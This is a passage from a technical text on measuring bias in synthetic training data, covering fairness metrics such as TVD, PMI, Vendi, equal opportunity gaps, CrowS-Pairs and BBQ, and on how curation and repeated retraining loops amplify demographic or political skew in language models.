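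The choice of criterion should depend on what the model will do. Representation and independence suit stories and other text that portrays people. Equal accuracy suits a service that answers everyone's questions, and the swap criterion suits advice in which the user's name is irrelevant. Equal opportunity best suits sorting job applications, where the main harm is overlooking a qualified person, but it assumes that the "correct" labels are fair.

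### Counts and associations in the data

To check representation, a developer can count the texts by group and role and compare the shares with a reference. Total variation distance puts the comparison into one number. If $p(c)$ is the reference share of category $c$ and $q(c)$ its share in the data,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q(c) - p(c)|.$$

No subgroup made up of these categories can be over- or underrepresented by more than this distance.

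In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) applied the formula to Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a set of one million fictitious Korean adults released by NVIDIA. Developers can put such personas into prompts to make a generator's texts more varied. Across 204 combinations of sex, age group and province, the dataset's distance was 1.81 percentage points from the April 2026 population register but 0.56 points from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Both distances are small, but the first is about three times the second, so developers who report such a distance should name the reference and its date.

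Correct totals can still hide wrong combinations. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found that the same dataset's overall split between men and women was within 0.1 points of the official one. The split within occupations was much less accurate:

| Occupation group | Women among the personas | Women in official statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
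| Professionals | 49.0% | 48.3% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |

Cramér's V measures the strength of such an association. It is 0 when sex and occupation are unrelated and 1 when every occupation contains only one sex. For the nurses and physicians above, it is 0.6. Bae obtained 0.209 for the personas and 0.362 for the official statistics, so the association is 58% as strong in the personas. When he checked how job titles had been sorted into occupations, that figure rose to between 71% and 73%. The personas therefore understate the association, but by an uncertain amount.

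Whether this deviation is a fault depends on the fairness criterion. A developer who wants independence might welcome more female machine operators. Bae treats the deviation as a failure to match reality but does not judge whether it is fair, because a deliberately counter-stereotypical dataset could produce the same numbers. Other errors in the dataset serve no obvious fairness goal. For example, only 1.1% of the dataset's men aged 19 to 25 are on active military duty, while the real figure for ages 19 to 22 is 26–29% because of conscription.

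The opposite distortion appears when a language model chooses the demographics itself. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar et al., 2025) used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to write more than a million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. The prompts required a gender and an ethnicity for each worker but gave no instructions about balancing them. In the median occupation, the most common gender made up 100% of the workers generated by DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini.

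An average over occupations can conceal this. If every chef is a woman and every truck driver a man, women can still make up half of the data. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy within each occupation,

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c),$$

which for two genders is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone has the same gender. The models averaged between 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.66 in US labour statistics.

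In 27 of the 164 model-occupation pairs, the models reversed the real majority rather than exaggerating it, 20 times in favour of women. For example, women are 20% of US software developers but 85% of those in Gemini's output. A model developer who assumes that synthetic data always exaggerates stereotypes, and adds counter-stereotypical examples for every occupation, would make such cases worse.

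On race, van der Linden and colleagues report average gaps from the labour statistics of −31 points for White workers, −9 for Black workers, +17 for Hispanic workers and +12 for Asian workers. The White figure probably overstates the problem. Most Hispanic workers also count as White in the official statistics, but the models gave fewer than 1% of their workers more than one label. Counting the models' Hispanic workers as White too would remove much of the White shortfall. It would hardly change the Black shortfall, which is large relative to the group's size.

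These two audits probably differ because the personas got their attributes in different ways. NVIDIA's pipeline draws attributes from a statistical model in which, according to its documentation, sex, education and other factors influence occupation independently. Bae could not establish that this caused the flattening. In the US audit, the language model filled in the gender and usually gave the most likely answer. Drawing sex and occupation together from a real table, then asking a model to write the biography, should avoid both problems.

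Free text often has no column for sex or occupation. Developers can instead measure how often words occur together, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

In the table of nurses and physicians, female nurses make up 40% of the biographies, but would make up 25% if gender and occupation were independent. The ratio is 1.6 and the PMI is 0.68. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to prefer stereotyped sentences more strongly when the words in them were more closely associated in the training data. PMI is therefore a useful warning sign, although its estimates are unreliable for rare words and texts that criticise a stereotype also raise that stereotype's PMI.

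### Diversity within a group

A group can have the right share of the data and the right mix of jobs and still consist of nearly identical people. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that language models flatten demographic groups in this way and have particular difficulty with minorities.

The Vendi Score measures a dataset's variety by using the similarity between texts to estimate how many are effectively different. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) used it to compare synthetic prompts with human-written ones and found that the synthetic prompts kept most of the variety. A score for the whole dataset can't show whether one group's texts are more repetitive than another's, so the developer should calculate a separate score for each group. The samples should be the same size, because larger ones tend to score higher.

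A dataset can also be balanced on one attribute but skewed on others. The persona bank in *PersonaFactory* (2026) has 743,010 profiles, 48.9% female and 49.1% male, but they are younger and more educated than a representative population, with many students and technology workers. Whether that matters depends on whom the bank should represent. Researchers often don't specify this. Of the persona studies reviewed in *Whose Personae?* (2025), 43% aimed at an unspecified "general population".

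### Bias in Bios

Balanced data does not guarantee a fair model, so the model needs its own tests. Bias in Bios is a collection of real English biographies covering 28 professions, each with a label for the person's profession and gender. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin use it to measure equal opportunity. For each profession $c$, they subtract the true positive rate for women from the rate for men:

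$$EO_c = \text{TPR}_{c,\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{c,\text{women}}.$$

They then square the 28 gaps and average them, so that gaps in favour of men and women don't cancel out. Their reported figures are the square root of that average, which puts the result back into percentage points:

$$\text{EO gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_c EO_c^2}.$$

The gap for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, rose from 10.3 points to 13.2 after further training on human-written biographies. Because the measure squares each profession's gap, large gaps count heavily. After that training, the model recognised male pastors 43.75 points more often than female ones. This profession alone accounts for 39% of the sum of squares, and without it the overall gap would be 10.5. A developer should therefore look at individual professions before concluding that a model has become less fair overall.

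Chance also inflates the score. Suppose the test contains 300 men and 30 women from one profession, and the model recognises 80% of each group in the long run. The measured difference then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{300} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.077,$$

or 7.7 points, even though the true gap is zero. Squaring turns this noise into apparent bias. Shuffling the gender labels within each profession and recalculating the gap shows how large a score chance alone would produce.

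The test has the advantage of using real biographies and a task that resembles screening applicants. But Proskurina and colleagues offer the model only two professions at a time, such as pastor or teacher, and the gap might differ with another pair. The labels cover only men and women, and the test doesn't measure how a model portrays either group when it writes.

### Likelihood gap, CrowS-Pairs and SoFA

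A language model's probabilities can differ between groups even when its answers don't. The likelihood gap on Bias in Bios is the average negative log-likelihood of women's biographies minus that of men's in the same profession. A positive gap means the model gives women's biographies a lower probability.

After training on human-written biographies, the average gap was −0.093. About 78% of that came from one profession, modelling (−2.03). The average over the other 27 was only −0.021, partly because the gaps for dietitians (−0.50) and chiropractors (+0.42) largely cancelled out. The average is therefore a poor summary. Even a single profession's gap is hard to interpret, because men's and women's biographies may differ in more than gender.

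CrowS-Pairs controls the content more tightly. It has 1,508 pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other contradicting it, with as little else changed as possible. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. A tiny difference in probability counts as much as a huge one. A model that has learned nothing about language should also score about 50%, so the score needs to be read alongside a measure of general ability.

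The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that CrowS-Pairs concentrates on US stereotypes and that some of its sentences may sound implausible, which could lower their probability for reasons unrelated to bias. According to the survey, most of the nine categories have 150 to 200 pairs each. A score from that many pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 7 or 8 points.

Retraining adds further variation. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 points, but their scores for physical appearance varied by 19.4. A developer who trains one model on curated data and one on uncurated data could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of curation.

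Another benchmark may also give the opposite answer. Yahia and colleagues found that leaving Reddit text out of the training data moved the race score in opposite directions on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet, a similar benchmark. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) adds that choices between stereotypes shift with the surrounding context, and cites the criticism that researchers rarely establish whether such benchmarks measure the bias they are supposed to. These benchmarks are better for finding specific associations to investigate than for certifying a model as fair.

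SoFA compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same stereotype across different identities. Any sentence containing a rare identity term tends to be improbable, so SoFA first adjusts for the probability of the term. A higher score means larger differences between identities, but it does not show which identity the model associates with the stereotype. Like CrowS-Pairs, SoFA measures the probabilities of prepared sentences, not what the model writes for users.

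These measures can give conflicting results even for a single round of training. After Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on the human-written biographies, its SoFA score rose from 0.425 to 0.509 and its preference for stereotyped sentences on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs rose from 55.6% to 57.8%, but the likelihood gap on the same sentences fell from 3.05 to 2.93.

### BBQ and name swaps

*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) describes the format of BBQ, a question-answering test. Each item has a short context, a question, and a choice between a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and "unknown". Only some contexts contain the information needed to answer. If the context is only that a man and a woman are waiting at a clinic, and the question is which one is the nurse, the right answer is "unknown".

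For these ambiguous questions, BBQ's standard bias score is

$$(1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\cdot\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers other than unknown}} - 1\right).$$

Very different models can get the same score. One model might answer "unknown" 95% of the time and choose the stereotype the other 5%, for a score of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Another might never answer "unknown" but choose the stereotype only 52.5% of the time, for a score of 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. Developers should report both how often the model answers "unknown" and how often its other answers match the stereotype. They should also report accuracy on the questions that have an answer, because a model that always says "unknown" looks perfectly fair on the ambiguous ones.

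The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, asked models about one group at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and also made them choose between two ("Mary or James?"). They measured the difference with a parity gap,

$$PG = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left(P^{+}(c) - P^{-}(c)\right),$$

where $C$ is the set of test cases and $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities of favouring each option. On a benchmark that hands out advantages, Llama-3.1-70B had a gender gap of about zero when the questions concerned one person. Forced to choose, it had a gap of 0.77 in favour of women, which means it picked the woman nearly nine times in ten. Offering a neutral answer reduced the number of definite choices, but those that remained were still skewed. When the context contained enough information to settle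 the question, the two formats gave no significantly different results.

A name-swap test should match the way people will use the model. If the model will rank applicants against each other, testing one application at a time could miss most of the bias. The developer should also reverse the order of the options, as Marcuzzi and colleagues did, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

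An average gap can hide changes that cancel out. If swapping a name helps women in 10% of cases and men in another 10%, the average gap is zero even though the name changed the result in a fifth of cases. The developer should count those changes too, and compare them with how often the answer changes when the model runs the same prompt again. Names can also suggest race, age or class, so a swap test needs many pairs of names. Some answers should change, such as medical advice that depends on sex.

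### Why loop studies use other tasks

Wang and colleagues excluded closed-question benchmarks such as BBQ from their loop experiments because they do not suit repeated data generation. An answer such as "B" gives the next model almost no text to learn from, and training repeatedly on the same questions would make them unreliable as a test. News continuations provide new text in every round.

The closed format suits a final test because the correct answers are fixed, so a developer can score thousands of responses without a judge model and compare models before and after curation. But the questions have to stay out of both the scorer's and the model's training data. Reddy and colleagues trained a bias reward model partly on sentences from BBQ, used it to train a language model, and then reported better results on BBQ. Some of that improvement may come from exposure to the benchmark's style,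 so their results on other benchmarks are better evidence.

Wang and colleagues measured disparate bias in a mathematics task as the difference between two groups of problems in the share the model solved on its first attempt. The easy, advantaged group consisted of problems from Chinese school exams, and the hard, disadvantaged group consisted of international olympiad problems.

Easy and olympiad mathematics problems are a poor substitute for groups of people because olympiad problems are harder for everyone, so even an ideal developer would expect a gap. With people, the developer can keep the task the same and vary only the group, as with the visa questions asked in two varieties of English. The mathematics gap can also shrink simply because the model gets worse. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on easy problems and from 20% to 15% on hard ones, a relative drop of a quarter on both,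 the gap narrows from 60 to 45 points.

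## How repeated selection and retraining change the skew

Each time a developer curates a dataset, the scorer's preferences skew it. Many developers then use the newly trained model to write the candidates for the next round of training. In this self-consuming loop, each round starts with the skew from the previous one, so a preference too small to notice in one batch can add up.

### The selection formula

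Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived how selection changes a model's output. They had image generators in mind, where a user sees four pictures and keeps one, but the mathematics applies to text as well. In each round, the current model draws $K$ candidates independently from its distribution $p_t$. A person or a scorer then picks candidate $x_k$ with probability

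$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{w_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}, \qquad w_i = e^{r(x_i)},$$

where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much the chooser likes $x$. If two texts differ in reward by 0.2, the better one wins a two-way choice 55% of the time.

Choosing candidates with probability proportional to $e^r$ shifts the data less than the immigration example's rule of always keeping the top candidate, because other factors can still affect the choice. If the scorer in that example favored left-leaning text and the candidates were otherwise equal, selecting from pools of four would turn an even split into 94% left-leaning text in one round.

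The next model trains only on the winners. A text $x$ can occupy any of the $K$ places in the pool, fills each with probability $p_t(x)$, and then has to beat the other $K-1$ candidates. If the new model reproduces the winners' distribution exactly, the share of $x$ becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x) = H_t(x)\,p_t(x), \qquad H_t(x) = K\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w}{w + w_2 + \dots + w_K}\right],$$

where $w = e^{r(x)}$ and $w_2, \dots, w_K$ are the weights of its rivals. The multiplier $H_t(x)$ is $K$ times the average chance that $x$ wins. It equals 1 for a text that wins exactly one time in $K$, and it can never reach $K$, so small pools limit how fast any text can spread. In a large pool, the denominator settles near $K$ times the average of $e^r$, which leaves

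$$p_{t+1}(x) \approx p_t(x)\cdot\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Suppose half of a model's articles lean left and half lean right, and every left-leaning article has a reward 0.2 higher than every right-leaning one. If each round of selection and retraining weights articles in proportion to $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, it multiplies the odds of left to right by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. The left-leaning share rises to 55% after one round, 73% after five (odds of $e^{1}$, or 2.72 to 1) and 88% after ten (odds of $e^{2}$, or 7.39 to 1).

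After $t$ rounds, each text's original probability has been multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{t\,r(x)}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same solution. That method maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model, and $t$ rounds of selection correspond to $\beta = 1/t$. A developer who only fine-tunes on favourites can therefore end up with the same model as one who trains directly on the reward.

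In the long run, only the texts with the highest reward remain. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so selection works fastest while the outputs still differ a lot in reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The scorer rated airplanes highest, and the retrained models produced more and more of them.

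### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes perfect retraining. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that this requires a model that can represent any distribution and training that finds the best fit exactly. Training a real model on a few thousand texts introduces errors that can push the skew in either direction.

The simple version also needs a large pool. Falahati and colleagues bound the error from a finite pool by a quantity that shrinks slowly, as $\sqrt{\log K / K}$, but the exact formula is easy to calculate for two sides. When the reward advantage is small, selection from $K$ candidates is about $(K-1)/K$ as strong as selection from a huge pool. Even with pools of four, an advantage of 0.2 raises the left-leaning share to 68% after five rounds and 82% after ten.

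Third, the formula assumes that all the candidates compete with each other. In news writing, the candidates in a pool all continue the same opening, so the formula applies to each opening separately. Selection can't change the lean if every left-leaning opening gets a left-leaning continuation and every right-leaning opening gets a right-leaning one. In the immigration example, the generator wrote 340 right-leaning continuations before scoring. A reward advantage of 0.2 for the left, applied within large pools, would reduce that to about 313 in one round, whereas the strict scorer left only 96.

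The example also gives every text on one side the same reward. In practice rewards vary within each side, and a side's share after selection depends on its average of $e^r$, which is heavily influenced by its highest-scoring texts. Suppose both sides have the same average reward and their rewards follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The left's average of $e^r$ is larger by a factor of $e^{(1^2-0.5^2)/2}$, or 1.45, so its share rises from 50% to 59% in one round. A developer who checks only that both sides get the same average score would miss this.

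The scorer also has to keep the same preferences throughout. Falahati and colleagues prove that alternating between rewards that favour different outputs can stop the model from collapsing onto one kind.

### Real data and accumulation in theory

Few developers train on curated synthetic text alone. Ferbach and colleagues also analyse a loop in which each round mixes it with a fixed set of reference data, such as human writing:

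$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-s)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + s\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference data, $H_t(x)$ is the multiplier from the selection formula, and $s$ is the synthetic share of the training data. Real data provably keeps the model within a bounded distance of the reference, but the model's average of $e^r$ also provably ends up above the reference's whenever rewards vary.

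Another safeguard is accumulation, in which the developer keeps the original data and every earlier synthetic set, and trains each new model on all of them. If the sets are equally large, the original data makes up half of the mix after one round but only one eleventh after ten.

With the 0.2 advantage, these rules give the following left-leaning shares. The real text is evenly split, and the pools are large unless the table gives a size.

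| Training data in each round | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated text only | 55% | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| Curated text only, pools of four | 54% | 68% | 82% | 100% |
| One-tenth real text | 54% | 67% | 75% | 79% |
| Half real text | 52% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Accumulation | 52% | 57% | 60% | Keeps rising, ever more slowly |

Accumulation works well over ten rounds because the early, less skewed sets stay in the mix. But the share of real text keeps shrinking, so the drift never fully stops. Keeping that share fixed stops the drift at a level that depends on how much real text the developer can supply.

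Both methods pull the model toward the make-up of the real data, so if 60% of the human articles lean right, they keep the model's output near 60% right-leaning.

### Political lean

*Bias Amplification*, the first detailed study of political bias under repeated retraining, used GPT-2. It started with the fine-tuned model that had been trained on an evenly split set and produced right-leaning articles 53.7% of the time. That model rewrote all 1,518 articles, the next model trained on the rewritten set, and so on for ten generations. The right-leaning share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly a third of the output, so left-leaning ones must have nearly disappeared.

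By the tenth generation, the text was largely incoherent. Even the first fine-tuned model wrote passages that repeated one sentence over and over. A classifier trained on real journalism may not label such text meaningfully, so the later percentages are weak evidence about political lean. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because current models write far better.

Wang and colleagues used larger models and a loop that also changes who supplies the prompts. Their first model trained on 5,000 real news excerpts. In each of three later rounds, the current model continued 5,000 openings, and the next model trained on the results. Left-leaning openings fell from 40% of the total to 22% as the simulated users left. A control run shrank their share in the same way but trained on the real continuations. These are the right-leaning shares for Llama-3.1-8B:

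| Training text and starting point | First model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, from the previous model | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Real, from the previous model | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Synthetic, from the base model | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Real, from the base model | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

When each round continued from the previous model, synthetic text added about 12 points beyond the change on real text, well outside the sampling error of a test with 1,000 articles. When each round restarted from the base model, the difference was only four points, about the most that sampling error alone would usually produce. Restarting seems to prevent some of the build-up, but each figure comes from one reported run and could change with another random seed.

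The January 2026 preprint is inconsistent about the starting data. One sentence in the main text gives 3,000 left-leaning articles and 2,000 right-leaning ones, but the dataset table gives 3,000 for the advantaged group, which the paper defines as right-leaning. The appendix also starts the disadvantaged group's share at 0.4. The sentence in the main text is therefore probably a slip, and right-leaning articles were probably the majority from the start. If so, the loop amplified an existing majority rather than reversing a left-leaning one.

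The shrinking share of left-leaning openings explains little of the drift. In the real-text control, the right-leaning share of the training data rose by 18 points, but the model's right-leaning share rose by only four or five. Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on Llama-2-7B with and without the shrinking. The right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when left-leaning openings became rarer, and to 74.6% when their share stayed at 40%. It reached 70.6% when they reused the same openings every round. Wang and colleagues conclude that user feedback speeds up the amplification, but the fresh openings could account for the whole difference between 70.6% and 74.0%.

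The idealised theory supports the same conclusion. A model that learned perfectly how to continue each opening would continue a given opening the same way regardless of how many openings came from each side, so changing the mix of openings could affect only its total output. In practice, a model does carry habits from common openings over to rare ones, but the Llama-2 result suggests this effect was minor over three rounds.

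Selection can't explain the drift either. In these runs the model wrote one continuation per opening, and the developer kept them all without scoring them. The GPT-2 loop also had no scoring or selection. Without selection, the formula's multiplier is exactly 1, so it predicts no change. The drift must come from something the formula leaves out, probably small errors in learning and generation that skew the output in the same direction each round. For example, a model that slightly overuses the most common phrases will write a training set with even more of them.

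The way these experiments generate text may add to the skew. GPT-2 always took the most probable next token when writing its training sets, which turns a slight preference into a consistent one. Wang and colleagues sampled their training text normally but used the most probable token in the final test. A model that leans right in 55% of its sampled continuations of an opening might therefore lean right every time in that test. A developer who will sample outputs in normal use should also sample them in the test.

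The models in these experiments all drifted right, but retraining doesn't always have that effect. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports that a loop can amplify, reduce or reverse a political lean, depending on the lean of the human data. It also found that the properties of text from one part of the internet, such as Reddit, had little influence on what models wrote for another, such as Wikipedia. Training on skewed news continuations might therefore have little effect on a model's encyclopaedia entries, and a test on news might overstate how much the model has changed overall.

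### Gaps between men and women

Proskurina and colleagues looked for a similar build-up in the equal opportunity gap, which measures how differently a model recognises men's and women's professions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. They then had the model generate a synthetic version of the whole set, trained it on that version, and repeated the process for five rounds.

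They generated the biographies in two ways. In the seeded version, the model received the first 30 tokens of a real biography and wrote the rest, so about half of an average biography was still human text. In the few-shot version, it received three real biographies from a profession and wrote a new one. They also compared a recursive loop, which keeps training the same model, with an iterative one that starts again from the original model each round.

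The table shows results for the recursive loop and for a control that kept training on the human-written biographies. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as science, law and medicine, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Synthetic rounds completed | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text: gap | Human text: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
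| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% | 12.6 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% | 11.3 | 38.2% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% | 12.4 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% | – | – |

For the human-text control, each row is one more pass through the same training procedure.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model visibly deteriorates, and call this "fairness collapse". Part of their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, where lower is better. In the seeded loop, perplexity fell from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap grew. But they measured it on each round's own training data, and synthetic text is often more predictable than human writing, so the drop may only mean that the training text became easier to predict. GPT-2's perplexity also fell while its articles became repetitive.

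MMLU is the more useful check, and it partly supports their claim. In the first seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while MMLU barely moved. The gap then stayed flat for two rounds as MMLU fell by more than six points. The gap grew most in round four, by which time the model had lost a fifth of its original score. Most of the total increase in bias therefore came after general ability had clearly declined.

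The few-shot run fits the claim for two rounds, after which the trend reverses. The gap rose to 18.8 before MMLU dropped sharply, then fell almost to its starting value as the model's performance approached the level of guessing. A likely reason is that a model that recognises professions less well overall has less room to recognise one group better than the other. The final gap of 13.5 therefore does not show that the model became fair again.

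In the control run, where the model trained only on human biographies, MMLU still fell by 7.6 points, probably because repeated training on such narrow material made the model forget other things. Most of the MMLU loss in the seeded loop can therefore be explained without synthetic text. The gender gap didn't rise in the control, so narrow training alone doesn't explain its rise in the seeded loop.

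The iterative loop provides the best evidence for an early rise. After one seeded round, the gap was 17.5 points, while MMLU and accuracy on the biographies were essentially unchanged. All 20 gaps that Proskurina and colleagues report after synthetic training, across both loops and both ways of generating text, are above the highest value in the human-text control. This is fairly convincing evidence that synthetic biographies widened the gap in this model.

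It's less clear that the gap keeps growing. In the iterative seeded loop, it went from 17.4 to 14.2 and back up to 18.3 in consecutive rounds, so changes of three or four points may be noise. The gaps for individual professions are even less stable. In the recursive seeded loop, the gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and back down to 12 over the last three rounds, which helps explain the jump in round four. The gap for the profession "model" changed sign twice.

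Some stereotypes became stronger and others weakened. The model's advantage in recognising female nurses grew from 9 points to 43, and its advantage for male attorneys grew from 21 to 49. But the gaps for rappers and surgeons, two mostly male professions, shrank. These results come from one very small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

*Bias Amplification* offers another argument that bias and deterioration are separate. It compared 66 versions of GPT-2 and found that, of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed along with political lean and 1,033 had weights that changed along with text quality. The two sets shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 or so expected if the sets were unrelated. This is some evidence against a shared mechanism, but correlations can't show that either set of neurons causes bias or deterioration.

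### Where bias did not grow

Some retraining loops reduce a measured bias. In the mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gap between easy and hard problems shrank over five rounds, but overall accuracy also fell. They attribute the narrowing partly to poor synthetic solutions. Making hard problems rarer slowed the decline of a 1.5-billion-parameter model but sped up that of a 7-billion-parameter one.

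Preference training gave more encouraging results in a preliminary experiment. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B write news continuations, built preference pairs using only a detector of incoherent text, and trained on the pairs with DPO. With the shrinking share of left-leaning openings, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% when training continued from the previous model, and to 62.5% when training restarted. With reused openings, it rose to 67.6% and then fell to 64.6%. Text quality improved in all three runs but had declined under supervised fine-tuning.

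Wang and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches the model to avoid undesirable patterns, including bias. A simpler explanation is that DPO learns from the difference between two responses. If the same model wrote both and the scores don't depend on politics, any slant the responses share largely cancels out. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response to cancel it. This would also fit the earlier finding about sycophancy in Olmo 3, whose chosen and rejected responses came from different models. Selecting only for quality isn't safe in general, since a quality scorer can give higher scores to one side's style.

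The evidence on accumulation mostly agrees with the theory. Wang and colleagues found that accumulation slowed the rise in right-leaning text for Qwen2.5-1.5B but never brought the share below its starting point, and that it didn't help Llama-2-7B when training continued from the previous model. It worked better in a second task, which measured a preference for factual over creative writing, and kept the model's results close to those with real data. The raw preferences in that task all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, but Wang and colleagues stretched them to fill the whole scale, so the plotted changes look larger than they are.

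*Bias Amplification* had reported a much stronger effect. With accumulation, GPT-2's right-leaning share fell from 53.7% to 42.7% over ten generations. Adding a random tenth of the real articles to each round gave 41.9%. The original articles probably explain much of the contrast, because GPT-2 was trained on an evenly split set, while the articles Wang and colleagues used favoured the right by three to two.

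Another run with GPT-2 supports this explanation. When the original articles were all centrist, the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though the developer kept adding real articles. The real articles kept the text from degrading, but they apparently came from the same centrist set and so pushed the model further toward the centre. A developer who relies on old data to control bias should first measure that data's political lean.

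Results from image models are also mixed. *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) gradually replaced the photographs in two large collections of captioned images with pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It then trained models on the mixtures and tested them for bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone. The synthetic pictures did not consistently make these biases worse. Unlike in the language experiments, the generator stayed the same throughout, so its errors could not compound. The results still show that training on a biased generator's output does not always make a model more biased.

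### Models that train on each other's text

Most real training sets contain text from several companies' models, but adding a second generator doesn't provide much protection against skew if it drifts in the same direction as the first. Wang and colleagues tested whether two models' biases would cancel out by having Qwen2.5-1.5B write half of each round's news continuations and Llama-3.1-8B the other half. The right-leaning share rose from 61.6% to 71.8% over three rounds, or to 69.6% when each round restarted from the base model.

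Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that keep training on mixtures of real data, their own outputs and each other's. They prove that the pair settles into a stable state if both models receive enough real data in every round. More curation by one developer can lower the reward in that state, although it raises the reward in a loop with a single model.

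Curating a model's data for political balance can make the model less balanced after repeated retraining. As a hypothetical example, suppose that curating model A's news articles directly raises its balance score by 1 point but also makes the articles 200 words shorter. Model B trains on these articles and loses 0.9 points of balance for every 100 words cut, perhaps because short articles quote only one side, so its score falls by 1.8 points. When A then trains on B's articles, its score also falls by 1.8 points, which leaves it 0.8 points lower than if its developer had not curated the data.

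Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example with a text model and an image model, but with their numbers the two models would never reach the stable state, because each full exchange multiplies one kind of deviation from it by about −1.6. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the example that the reversal can happen in practice.

In one experiment, researchers trained two image generators on CIFAR-10 with opposite preferences, one for warm colours and one for cool ones. Each round used 8,000 images per model, half real and half curated. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images for the warm model, which raised the curated share of its data to 60%. When at most 30% of the warm model's synthetic images came from the cool model, the extra curation raised the warm model's reward. When the cool model supplied more than that, the extra curation lowered the reward in one setting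 and made little difference in another, where the models were so closely linked that neither produced many images its users liked. The extra images also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of curation.

For a developer balancing political text, the closest parallel is a pool that includes candidates from a model with a different slant. Selecting the best of those candidates may still mean training on that model's slant, and selecting more of them makes the problem worse. The developer should record which model wrote each candidate and compare the slant of each model's text before adding more curated text.

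An ordinary test may not reveal how a model has been influenced by training on another model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues also paired two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one meant to summarise long articles and the other to paraphrase short texts, and trained each entirely on data from the other. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other's inputs improved. Similarly, a model that learns to summarise from another company's outputs might pick up a political slant that shows in its summaries but not in a test of news continuations.

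## Selecting outputs with rule-based rewards

The news-writing models drifted right even though nobody had scored their output. A developer can use selection to counter this kind of drift, by writing rules for the texts and discarding candidates that don't fit. A rule-based reward checks each candidate against the rules and adds up the results, with an explicit weight on each rule. When a text gets a surprising score, the developer can see which rule caused it, which is hard to do with a reward model trained on thousands of preference judgments.

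### Origins in safety training

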